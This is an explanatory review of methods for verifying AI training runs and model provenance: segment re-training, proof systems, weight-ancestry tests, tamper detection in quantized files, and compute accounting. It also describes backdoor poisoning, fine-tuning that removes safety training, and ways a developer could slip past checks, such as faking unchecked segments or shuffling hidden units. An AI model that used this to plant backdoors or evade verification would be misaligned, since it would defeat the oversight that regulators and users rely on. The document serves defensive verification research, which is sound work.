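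Added data is much harder to find, because the verifier can't test for memorization of passages it doesn't know about. When the researchers added 50% more web text to one segment, the memorization test showed no difference. But the extra training moved the weights noticeably further than usual, as did a 5% addition of code from GitHub, which differs more from the declared text. In both cases, re-training the segment showed that the recorded checkpoint didn't match. A developer could drop some declared data to bring the movement back to normal, but the omission test might then catch this.

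Choi and colleagues say that their protocol would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and that it can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. It can also miss small direct edits to the weights. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known beforehand, so the developer can't commit to its order.

### How many segments to re-run

The tests that need little computation add about 1.3% to the compute used in a run, whereas re-training one of the 18 GPT-2 segments repeats 5.6% of the run. To re-train a segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the next recorded checkpoint. The error is the distance between the re-trained and recorded checkpoints, divided by their average distance from the starting checkpoint.

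If the tests that take little compute reveal nothing, the verifier has to choose segments at random. If a fraction ρ of the segments has been replaced, n random checks will all miss them with probability (1 − ρ)^n, so a 95% chance of finding at least one takes 29 checks at ρ = 0.1 and 299 at ρ = 0.01. This formula assumes the verifier can pick the same segment twice, which hardly matters in a very long record but does in a short one. If only one segment out of 1,000 has been replaced, checking n different segments finds it with probability n/1,000, so a 95% chance takes 950 checks.

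| Segments replaced, out of 1,000 | Checks for a 95% chance | Without picking any segment twice | Share of the run repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 29 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 299 | 258 | 25.8% |
| 1 | 2,995 | 950 | 95% |

Shorter segments can greatly reduce how much of the run the verifier must repeat. Suppose the developer saves 100 times as many checkpoints. If the one false segment was false throughout, it becomes 100 false segments out of 100,000, and about 3,000 checks, covering 3% of the run, are enough. If the developer altered only a single batch, just one of the shorter segments is false, and the verifier must again repeat 95% of the run.

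More checkpoints also need more storage. One copy of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, takes about 810 gigabytes (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*). A thousand copies would take 810 terabytes, and 100,000 would take 81 petabytes.

The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false segment. If checks detect only 80% of false segments, the verifier needs 36 checks instead of 29 at ρ = 0.1. False alarms are a bigger problem. If an honest segment fails 1% of the time, an honest developer has a 25% chance of at least one failure in 29 checks and a 95% chance in 299. The verifier therefore can't reject a record because of one failure. It can re-train the failed segment several times, as Choi and colleagues suggest, to see whether the recorded checkpoint is a clear outlier.

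Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested the formula on neural networks with at most 500,000 parameters. They fabricated the last 10% of each run and checked ten random segments. The formula predicts that at most 35% of these runs should pass, and 31% to 49% did, depending on the type of network. The excess was mostly because the random draws happened to miss the fabricated segments more often than expected. In one case, however, the verifier checked a false segment and passed it. The first 35 of the segment's 50 steps were genuine, so its error was 0.58, just under that verifier's tolerance of 0.65.

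A tolerance of 0.65 is very loose, since it lets the recorded checkpoint be wrong by up to 65% of the distance the weights moved. Nguyen and colleagues set each tolerance at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest re-runs, with a small minimum. The tolerances for their image classifier were between 0.05 and 0.84, because the chip's calculations weren't exactly repeatable.

As with logged answers, the developer has to commit to its checkpoints before it learns which ones the verifier will check. In SciCheck, the developer publishes one hash for each epoch's checkpoints, then keeps the selected segments and deletes the rest, which cuts storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the total number of checks is fixed and the verifier reveals them epoch by epoch, the developer knows when the last one has passed and can fake the rest of the run without being checked. Selecting each segment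 independently with a fixed probability would prevent this.

### Why a small share can matter

The effect of training data isn't proportional to its amount, so even a false 0.1% of a run may matter. Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning alone. A backdoor can leave most of a model's behaviour unchanged.

Planting a backdoor in a language model may take a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, regardless of the model's size, according to work by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) cited in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026). If this holds, samples that make up 1% of one dataset would make up 0.001% of a dataset a thousand times as large, so random checks would become less likely to find them as runs grow.

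A small share of a large run is also a large amount of computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. One percent of that would be enough to repeat Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run about 58,000 times, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

### What others have built on it

In their working paper on international agreements, Baker and colleagues generalise the protocol into two conditions. A declaration is *faithful* if running the declared work gives the declared result. It is *unique* if nobody could in practice produce the same record except by doing that work. Re-running random parts tests the first condition. To test the second, the verifier has to add constraints that are hard to meet with a forged record, such as the seeded data order and the memorization test.

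Baker and colleagues list many other possible constraints. The verifier could require the losses at successive checkpoints to follow the known relation between model performance and the amount of training. A cap on the developer's total computing would limit how much it could use to search for a forgery, although enforcing the cap means accounting for all its chips. The verifier also has to inspect the training code, because a program could load stored weights while appearing to train. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which constraints would be enough, and that researchers have tested them only in limited experiments.

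All of this requires the developer to show someone its data, code and weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. It also proposes that individual chips occasionally save a snapshot of their memory, ideally with a signature. Both these snapshots and the checkpoints the developer handed over would then have to be consistent with the declared run.

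*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that does not use the training data. The verifier takes a stretch of the recorded checkpoints and constructs artificial data that would move the weights along a similar path. It then trains new models on this artificial data and measures their accuracy on real test data. A forged record tends to yield poor artificial data, so when several parties claim the same model, the verifier accepts the claim of the party whose record leads to the highest accuracy.

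This is a clever way to settle an ownership dispute, but it doesn't carry over easily to partial substitution, because a developer who replaced a tenth of its data still trained the model, and there is normally no rival record to compare with. Artificial data made from its checkpoints might be perfectly good.

Liu and Sharma's software goes further towards catching added data. After every update, it multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix to get a much smaller set of numbers, then hashes these numbers, together with hashes of the batch, into a signed chain. It replays a random 1% of the updates. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

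In their comparison, the memorization test couldn't reliably detect added data, while their own method caught nearly all additions large enough to poison a model. But they spread the added data evenly over the run. If a developer altered only one update, the replay would have a 99% chance of missing it. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the program that signs the chain, even though that program runs on the developer's own computers.

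Hardware can do the signing instead. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype that uses a security chip found in most servers to bind the code and data of a training run to the resulting weights. The prototype works only for fine-tuning, and no third party had audited it at publication.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it followed the declared procedure without revealing its data, weights or architecture. The verifier could also ask questions about the hidden data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first proves that the committed dataset produced the committed weights. Auditors can then request further calculations and receive proofs that the answers are right.

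Training is expensive to prove because it is much longer than generating a single answer, and each step depends on the one before. *OVIG* (2026) describes current proof systems as too expensive and hard to deploy for routine training of large models. VeriLoRA, one of the systems reviewed by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving 18,000 steps one after another would take 52 days, and full training involves far more calculation per step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also quote an earlier estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of a frontier training run by about 500,000.

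Another weakness of existing systems is that they replace the chip's floating-point numbers with fixed-precision whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design they think could avoid both problems. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a description of the procedure. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step, while a device owned by the auditor records the traffic between machines. The auditor later picks steps at random. For each one, the developer repeats the calculation and proves that a sample of the resulting numbers agrees with the hashes and the recorded traffic.

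The proofs would take little compute because they cover only a sample of the numbers in a step. If 1% of those numbers are wrong, the probability that 4,605 random checks miss them all is about 10⁻²⁰. But the developer would prove only the steps that the auditor picks, so the chance of picking a false step follows the same arithmetic as for segments. A single false step in a long run would probably go unchecked, unless it also left a mismatch in the recorded traffic that someone noticed. The proofs add secrecy and certainty for the steps that the auditor picks, but they don't increase the share of the run that is checked.

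The researchers estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, or mid-2029 counting from June 2026. They expect it to add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of this would pay for making the calculations exactly repeatable. Nobody has measured the total added cost on a real system.

The 36 months seem optimistic. The paper lists 13 open problems, and the riskiest is proving the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters. It says that failure would force a redesign and that nobody has yet produced such a proof, but it also credits VeriLoRA with proving backward passes on a far larger model. Presumably the open problem is to do so with the chip's real floating-point arithmetic, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The design also leaves out models that activate only some of their weights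 for each token, and reinforcement learning, which its developers describe as increasingly important for the most capable models.

### When no honest run exists to compare with

Several of these checks require the verifier to know what a normal record looks like, including how far the weights should move in a segment, how smoothly the validation loss should fall, and how close an honest re-run should come to the recorded checkpoint.

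SciCheck gets this information by having the verifier do a complete reference run. Verification then costs 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as repeating the training, which is affordable only for small models. A single reference run may also be unrepresentative. Nguyen and colleagues tuned the statistical part of their check to reject fewer than 5% of honest runs. With new reference runs, it rejected 5.2% to 9.6% of honest runs on average, mostly because one reference run for each type of network was atypical.

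Nobody is likely to pay to train the largest models a second time. Choi and colleagues instead compare each segment of the run with its neighbours, which works if most of the record is accurate. If the developer added data to every segment, all the movements would be larger and none would stand out. Re-training a few random segments could reveal the added data, but only if its effect exceeds the ordinary variation between re-runs.

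That variation limits what the verifier can detect, even with more sampling. Suppose honest re-runs of a segment differ by up to 3% of the distance the weights move during it. A few inserted documents that shift the weights by 1% of that distance would pass, even if the verifier re-ran the segment containing them. Repeating the re-run would measure the normal range more precisely, but the recorded checkpoint would probably still lie inside it.

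A developer could shrink the range by making its calculations exactly repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips by 1.6% to 8.2%. The developer has to do this during the original run, so it can't help with models that already exist. Even then, a mismatch wouldn't always prove cheating, because chips occasionally miscalculate without reporting an error. Distinguishing such faults from deliberate changes is another of the researchers' 13 open problems. A verifier would need honest runs on similar hardware to know how many such errors to expect.

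## Finished weights as evidence of borrowed or altered parts

If a developer publishes a model's weights without any record of the training, a verifier can compare them with the weights of other models, because a part taken from elsewhere may still resemble its source. Two accusations of such borrowing arose in South Korea in January 2026, during a state-backed contest to build *foundation models* (large general-purpose models) that don't depend on foreign ones.

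The Ministry of Science and ICT had chosen five teams in August 2025. It required each model to be Korean from design through *pre-training*, the long first stage of training. According to Kim's *네이버도 '독자 AI 사업' 자격 논란…"中 큐웬 비전 인코더 채택*, the conditions excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models and required that there be no licensing problem with another company's model. They didn't define "from scratch", which soon became the usual phrase for the contest's requirement.

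### The accusation against Upstage

On December 30, 2025, the start-up Upstage presented Solar Open 100B, a model it said it had trained from scratch. Within two days, the head of another start-up, Sionic AI, said publicly that Solar Open 100B appeared to be a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026) describes the evidence. It came from the *normalization layers*, which keep a model's activations in a workable range. Each one contains a list of scales, and the model multiplies its activations by them. The accuser compared the lists using *cosine similarity*,

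cos(a, b) = Σ a(i)b(i) / √(Σ a(i)² × Σ b(i)²),

which is 1 when two lists are proportional to each other. The result was 0.989. The accuser expected about 0.38 from independent models with a similar structure, and called the result proof that Solar's layers came from GLM. Sim, in *업스테이지 ‘중국 AI 모델 복사’ 주장에 “검증하겠다*, quotes a figure of 96.8% from the same analysis.

The trouble is that developers usually set all these scales to about 1 before training, and training moves them only a little. Take two lists that have nothing to do with each other:

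a = (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) and b = (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9).

Their cosine similarity is 4.00/4.04, or 0.99. More generally, if the scales in two unrelated lists average 1 and have a standard deviation of s, the cosine similarity is about 1/(1 + s²). A standard deviation of just over 0.1 gives 0.989, so we would expect the accuser's figure from two independent models whose scales had drifted by about a tenth.

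The *Pearson correlation* avoids this problem by subtracting each list's average before comparing them. For the two lists above, it is exactly 0. Cho Kyung-hyun, a computer scientist at New York University, recommended it for these layers. For Solar and GLM, it was close to 0. Upstage also reported cosine similarities of 99% with other models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B.

The low correlation is decent evidence against copying, because fine-tuning usually leaves normalization layers almost unchanged. Cisco's tool for tracing where models come from uses these layers as one of its five fingerprints for that reason. But they hold only 0.000387% of Solar's parameters, or about 387,000 out of 100 billion, so they are weak evidence of whether the rest of the model was copied. The accuser had explained differences in other parts of the model by saying that Upstage must have retrained them. That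 made the claim of copying hard to refute from the weights, since any difference could be attributed to retraining.

Critics also alleged that Upstage had made its tokenizer by adding 45,000 tokens to GLM's 151,000. Upstage replied that the two tokenizers shared only about 80,000 tokens, around 40% of its own vocabulary. Even a complete match wouldn't have proved that Upstage's model was derived from GLM, because many independently trained models share a tokenizer. Cisco's tool ignores tokenizers for this reason when it tests whether two models are related.

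### The records Upstage showed

Upstage responded on January 2 by publicly presenting its training records, including checkpoints and graphs of the loss and the number of tokens processed, all from the logging service Weights & Biases. The loss started high and fell steadily. A run that began with a trained model's weights would normally start with a much lower loss, so these records are more direct evidence about the accusation than the normalization layers are.

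The records were still Upstage's own, and a graph doesn't prove that the run it shows produced the published weights. Someone would have to examine the checkpoints and re-run parts of the training to prove that.

The accuser apologised on January 3 for making the accusation so abruptly, and soon afterwards conceded that the method had limits. By then the ministry had decided to collect its own evidence. ZDNet Korea's *고석현發 中 모델 의혹에 정부도 '움찔'…국가대표 AI 개발 경로까지 본다* reports that the ministry would require each of the five teams to submit its final model and several checkpoints, which the Telecommunications Technology Association and a panel of experts would examine.

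Upstage passed the first round on January 15. Presumably the examiners found nothing disqualifying, but the result doesn't show how closely they looked. Upstage also passed the second round in August (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*), and the ministry expects to name two finalists in February 2027.

### Naver's borrowed encoder

The second accusation was about the *vision encoder* in Naver Cloud's entry, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, a model that handles images and sound as well as text. A vision encoder turns images into numbers that the language model can use. In early January, developers pointed out that the encoder's weights closely resembled those of an encoder in Alibaba's Qwen models. Korean newspapers reported that the cosine similarity and Pearson correlation were high, but gave no figures.

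A high Pearson correlation is much stronger evidence than the cosine similarity in the Solar case, because a shared average can't produce it. In any case, Naver agreed that it had used an outside encoder. According to Segye Ilbo's *프롬 스크래치 논란…네이버 "전략적 채택 사항*, Naver said it had published its technical choices and licences on Hugging Face and in a technical report. If so, it hadn't hidden the substitution, and the only question was whether the rules allowed it.

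Naver compared the encoder to an optic nerve, said it could replace the encoder at any time, and said the model's "brain" was entirely its own. Critics answered that the encoder also performs part of the brain's function because it determines which visual details matter. Asia Business Daily's *네이버클라우드, AI 모델 '독자성' 논란에 "자체 기술로 교체 가능"* cites an industry estimate that the encoder accounts for about 12% of the model's parameters. In the same article, a ministry official says the ministry had set no concrete standard for "from scratch" and calls it an abstract concept on which people disagree.

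Upstage had said at its presentation that a developer trains from scratch if it starts with random weights and does the training itself, even if it borrows a standard *architecture* (the arrangement of a model's layers) and the code that runs it. Other rules could lead to different verdicts on the same measurements. A stricter rule might also forbid borrowed architectures, and Solar Open could then have failed even with no copied weights. A looser one might cover only the language model, and Naver would then have passed.

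When the ministry announced the first-round results on January 15, it ruled that developers must reset borrowed weights and train them again. The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule* reports that Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung called this "the minimum condition for independence". Naver Cloud had scored well on performance and usability, but the ministry eliminated it over the encoder. It also eliminated NC AI for weak performance.

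Cho called the decision on Naver regrettable, and other researchers objected that using ready-made encoders is normal practice. The ministry's reading still fits its original conditions fairly well. If Alibaba changed the licence for its encoder, a Korean model that relied on it could face the problem the contest was meant to avoid. But it would have been fairer for the ministry to state the rule about weights in 2025, before the teams built their models.

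### Testing for a shared starting point

If "from scratch" is defined as starting from random weights, a verifier can test whether a model was trained from scratch. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind the rank test for text) describes one way to do this. The null hypothesis is that two models started from independent random weights. Two models that did so count as independent even if they trained on the same data or one learned from the other's answers.

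The test relies on the order of a model's *hidden units*. Each block of a language model contains thousands of these units, which respond to different patterns in the input. Their order is arbitrary. If a developer swapped units 5 and 900 along with all their connections, the model would give the same answers. So there is no reason for unit 5 in one model to resemble unit 5 in an independently trained one. But fine-tuning normally keeps the units in their original places.

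The verifier takes a weight matrix from the same block of both models, with one row for each hidden unit. It calculates the cosine similarity between every row of the first matrix and every row of the second, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. If unit i in the first model pairs with unit π(i) in the second, and there are h units, the *Spearman rank correlation* is

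r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)).

If every unit pairs with its counterpart, r is 1. If only the third and fourth of five units have swapped places, the sum is 2 and r is 0.9. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely, and r typically differs from 0 by about 1/√h. For 10,000 units that is 0.01, so even a correlation of 0.1 would be overwhelming evidence of shared ancestry.

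The verifier then converts r into a *p-value*, the probability that independent models would give a correlation at least this high, and combines the p-values from all the blocks. The verifier doesn't need a collection of models known to be independent, because the arbitrary order of the units determines what correlations to expect by chance.

The Solar accusation lacked a chance level of this kind. If the accuser had shuffled one model's scales and recalculated the cosine similarity, it would have stayed at about 0.99, because the Pearson correlation was near 0 and so the real order matched no better than a random one.

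### Further training and shared components

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 models with the same 7-billion-parameter architecture, which form 210 pairs. In 69 of these pairs, the models shared an ancestor or one descended from the other. All 69 had p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. Comparisons of Llama 2 with independent models gave ordinary p-values, such as 0.16 and 0.60.

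Further training barely weakened the result. Llemma, a descendant of Llama 2, had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2, and its p-value was still too small to represent. Comparing the models' outputs worked much less well. CodeLlama also descends from Llama 2, but its next-token probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did.

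The researchers also checked whether similar training causes false alarms. They trained two models with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights, and compared them at four points, the last after 18 billion tokens. Across four versions of the test, the 16 values ranged from 0.027 to 0.93, about what one would expect by chance. This shows that using the same data and architecture doesn't make two models look related early in training, though real models train for far longer.

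If two models share only one component, averaging similarity over the whole model could hide the match. Combining p-values avoids this. The usual method, which Zhu and colleagues use, adds up −2 ln(p) over all the blocks. An independent block contributes 2 on average, so 32 independent blocks give about 64, with a standard deviation of about 11. If one block is a copy with a p-value of 10⁻⁵⁰, it adds 230 and raises the total to about 292, which makes the copying obvious.

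The verifier can also test components separately to find which ones match another model's. Zhu and colleagues found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B shares its embedding layer and some of its attention matrices with Mistral 7B, although the two have different architectures. They also identified the blocks that Meta probably took from Llama 3.1 8B to make Llama 3.2 3B. In principle, the same approach would work for a borrowed vision encoder.

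A developer could defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units after copying a model. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version, which pairs the units twice, using two different sets of activations, and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling the units changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree. This version doesn't give exact p-values, but its results for 141 pairs of independent models were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. It also detected a copied model after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 *feed-forward layers* (which contain the hidden units) with a newly trained one. The researchers couldn't test every possible way of disguising a copy.

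More drastic rebuilding can hide a model's ancestry from other tools. Cisco's tool, which combines several measurements of the weights, misclassified 4 of 111 test pairs. These pairs involved a rebuilt vocabulary or a severely shrunken model, for example one cut from 12 layers to 4.

A positive result doesn't show which model came first or whether both descend from a third. A developer could also get a negative result without having worked alone, by training a model from random weights on another model's answers. Contest organizers who wanted to forbid this would need a different rule and different evidence.

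### Altered copies of a known model

Ancestry tests work because they tolerate a lot of further training, so they can't tell a faithful copy from one with a few altered weights. This limitation matters to people who run models on their own computers. They often download quantized files made by third parties, and even if the developer signed the original weights, the signature doesn't cover those files.

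The natural check is to quantize the original weights again and compare the two files. But untampered files can differ between processors, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* examines how often an outsider could rebuild a file exactly, using 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of files in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. The researchers could find the original weights and any calibration data for up to 148 of them. But none recorded the processor, compiler and compiler settings, so none met the researchers' standard for an exact rebuild.

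They then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. They reproduced one file using only the published instructions. They reproduced seven on one type of processor when they also supplied the right compiler setting and the precision of each part of the model, but they never found the settings behind the eighth.

Calibration was another obstacle. Many publishers first run the model on sample text to measure which weights matter most. When the researchers repeated this step with the same text, they got slightly different measurements, which changed 141 of the 335 arrays of weights in the file. A verifier therefore needs the publisher's measurements, not just the text.

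### The detection floor

If an exact rebuild isn't possible, the verifier can check whether the differences look like those between honest builds. Quantization software stores weights in small groups and rounds each weight to one of a few evenly spaced values. It searches for the spacing that causes the least error, and a tiny difference in arithmetic can make it choose a different one. Many of the resulting changes are very small. In 4-bit copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, two honest builds differed in 0.22% of the weights, and the median difference among those weights was 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in that part of the model.

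Moving a weight to the next available value changes it by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as much. The researchers therefore counted only the weights that differed by more than 0.1. They altered randomly chosen weights by one step and found the smallest share that they could reliably distinguish from honest variation. This share is the *detection floor*, and it depends on which software environments the verifier has to allow:

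| What the verifier must allow | Weights that differ by more than 0.1 in honest files | Detection floor |
|---|---|---|
| One known pair of builds that differ little | 0.018% | 0.02% |
| One known pair that differ more | 0.13% to 0.19% | 0.1% |
| Any of five pairs | Up to 0.19% | About 0.2% |

In the second row, the floor is lower than the honest difference because the verifier knows how much difference to expect and can detect an extra 0.1%. In the last row, the verifier doesn't know which pair it is looking at, so it has to accept any difference up to 0.19%. Someone who tampers with a file from one of the quieter builds starts with a difference of 0.018% and can use most of the remaining allowance.

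In this model, about 200,000 random alterations could go unnoticed if the verifier knew the pair of builds, and about 2 million if it had to allow for all five. Adding a noisier build to the list would raise the number further. A composite null hypothesis makes tests of text less sensitive in the same way. The exact figures come from a single family of models, so the number that could go unnoticed in other models may be higher or lower.

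The floor also applies only to randomly placed alterations. Someone who chooses which weights to alter can do more with far fewer changes. The researchers changed a model's answers to two chosen prompts while staying within every limit they had set for honest files. A file that passes the statistical check may still contain a harmful change.

Rebuilding a file exactly is much safer, and it may not be hard for new files. One compiler setting removes most of the differences between processors, and it had no measurable effect on quality in the one model tested. As of September 2026, it wasn't the default in llama.cpp, the program that makes most GGUF files. If publishers used it and recorded the rest of their settings, a single altered weight would give the published file a different hash from the rebuilt copy.

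The verifier would then do best to rebuild the whole file. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million separately stored blocks of weights, and a verifier choosing blocks at random would need to check about 810,000 for a 95% chance of finding one of 100 altered blocks. Even a perfect match shows only that the file is faithful to the original weights, and an honest rebuild would reproduce any backdoor the developer had planted in them.

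## Data centres whose whole workload must be accounted for

A verifier can compare weights only if it has them. If two rival states agreed to limit AI development, each would worry most about models that the other trained or ran in secret. Baker and colleagues therefore separate declared work from undeclared work. The verifier has to check that declared work is described truthfully and follows the rules, and it has to look for undeclared work both in known data centres and in data centres that nobody has declared.

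The operator in this case may be a state acting with its companies and chip makers, so the verifier can't rely on the chips or the software that reports what they did.

### Adding up the chip-hours

*Compute accounting* is a way to look for hidden use of known data centres. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips did. The verifier counts the chips and the hours they ran, checks the register, and subtracts the declared work from the total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the operator's aim as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

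Take a site with 10,000 chips that runs for 90 days. Its capacity is

10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours.

Suppose the verifier can account for 97% of this. The other 3% is 648,000 chip-hours. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is enough for

648,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 9 × 10²³ operations.

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The unexplained time is enough for only about 9% of that many operations, so the site couldn't have hidden such a run. But eleven sites of this size could have done it together, if the operator could spread one run across them. The share of unexplained time a verifier can tolerate therefore has to shrink as the operator's total number of chips grows. A 3% share would also leave plenty of compute for smaller violations, such as fine-tuning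 a model to remove its safety training.

### How efficiently the chips worked

The register lists computations, so the verifier has to convert them into hours. One method that Baker and colleagues propose is

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization),

where *utilization* is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. This can be anything from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

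Suppose an honest operator achieves 40%, but the verifier assumes 50% because a skilled operator could reach it. The verifier then credits only four-fifths of the hours the work took, so a fifth of an honest site's time looks unexplained. If the verifier assumes 40% and the operator secretly reaches 50%, the operator finishes its declared work in four-fifths of the time and can use the rest for other work. At the example site, the spare time would be 4.3 million chip-hours, enough for about 8 × 10²⁴ operations at the higher speed. So 3% is optimistic for this method alone.

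Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could assume a high utilization and help honest operators reach it. The verifier could also compare each chip's power use with what the declared work should need, although the studies of current and telemetry show that this is hard. Throughput also varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3.

An operator can also fill the register with work it never did, such as a second run of the same job or the many calculations in a piece of declared code that it never carried out. Each false hour in the register hides an hour of undeclared work. Compute accounting therefore works only if the verifier also checks that the declared work took place, for example by re-running random parts of it.

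*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a simpler check for an agreement that bans only large training runs. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text but not the updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors could enforce this limit with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. However, it might also block permitted work with images or video, and new training methods that need less communication could defeat it.

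### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues don't want to rely on any single method. They describe six layers of evidence, and argue that a complete version of each could verify compliance on its own:

| Layer | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | The rival state may control the chips or their manufacture |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
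| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements, combined with re-running | Converting measurements into amounts of work is imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

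The technical layers are not fully independent. Taps and sensors would both rely on secure computers to analyse the data and repeat some of the work, so a flaw in those computers could weaken both layers.

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. GPT-4 had 287 named contributors, and Google's first Gemini models had 1,254. To protect whistleblowers, the operator could be required to send many employees to private meetings in a building that the verifier controls. If every meeting lasted the same amount of time, the operator couldn't tell who had reported something. But a state might use only a few carefully chosen people for a violation, and AI may reduce the number it needs.

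### Checks built into the chips

The first layer depends on *secure boot*, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate identifying the model, code and data used in each job. A more ambitious version would prevent the chip from running jobs that broke the rules. Smuggled chips would then be useless for forbidden work wherever they ended up.

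Some of the necessary technology exists. NVIDIA, Google and Huawei have built or announced trusted execution environments, and UK AISI has used such hardware in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand attacks by a determined state. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

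Another option is to put a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Both states would still have to trust the added processor.

### One request through Cankaya's design

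In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-risk non-profit, Cankaya describes a system in which two rival states each rely on their own computers and check what the other's computers send out. Cankaya advises against trying to build complex chips that both states can trust. The only parts both have to trust are simple optical and other analog ones. A fibre splitter, for instance, can be made of fused strands of glass, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

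When a customer sends a question to a model on a monitored group of servers, the question and the answer both travel over optical fibre. A *network tap* on the fibre copies everything that passes, including file transfers and other customers' messages. The tap cuts the data into pieces without interpreting it, hashes each piece and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Like the hashes of checkpoints in a training record, these commit the operator to the data without revealing it.

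The operator doesn't trust the verifier's tap, so the operator receives a copy of the hashes and recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic. It would notice if the tap sent anything else. The tap could still hide a message in the timing or brightness of its light signals, so the operator's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back before it leaves the site. The tap gets a copy of the new signal, so the operator can't alter a hash unnoticed. The operator also stores the traffic and lists which pieces contain which question and answer.

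Perhaps months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link into a closed environment at the operator's site. The operator must supply the matching traffic and everything needed to repeat the calculation exactly, including the weights, the software and the batch size at each step.

At least three separate groups of computers receive this material, including one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each group reassembles the question and answer, checks them against the hashes and runs the model again. It then checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether the answer suggests a forbidden use. A verdict leaves the environment only if all the groups agree.

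A party may not trust even its own fast AI chips, because they are so complex. It can have a simple, secure computer send the question to a fast chip without revealing the answer the operator claimed, so that a compromised chip can't simply repeat it.

### Why the tap doesn't judge what it records

The tap has to process all the traffic at full speed, and it has access to the operator's secrets. Cankaya therefore wants it to have fixed circuits and no software that an attacker could change. Judging whether a request broke the rules takes powerful, adaptable software, but only a small sample has to be judged, and this can be done slowly. The closed environment might fit into three server racks, which guards can watch much more closely than a whole data centre.

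Separating the two steps also lets the verifier examine old records with better software developed later, so an operator that wanted to cheat would have to evade future tests.

The operator has to keep the records. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing prompts and answers for a month would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of processing them. Cankaya's taps record other traffic too, which the operator would also have to store or be able to reproduce. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than cost, since some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep their data. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could store their own data and hand it over when challenged.

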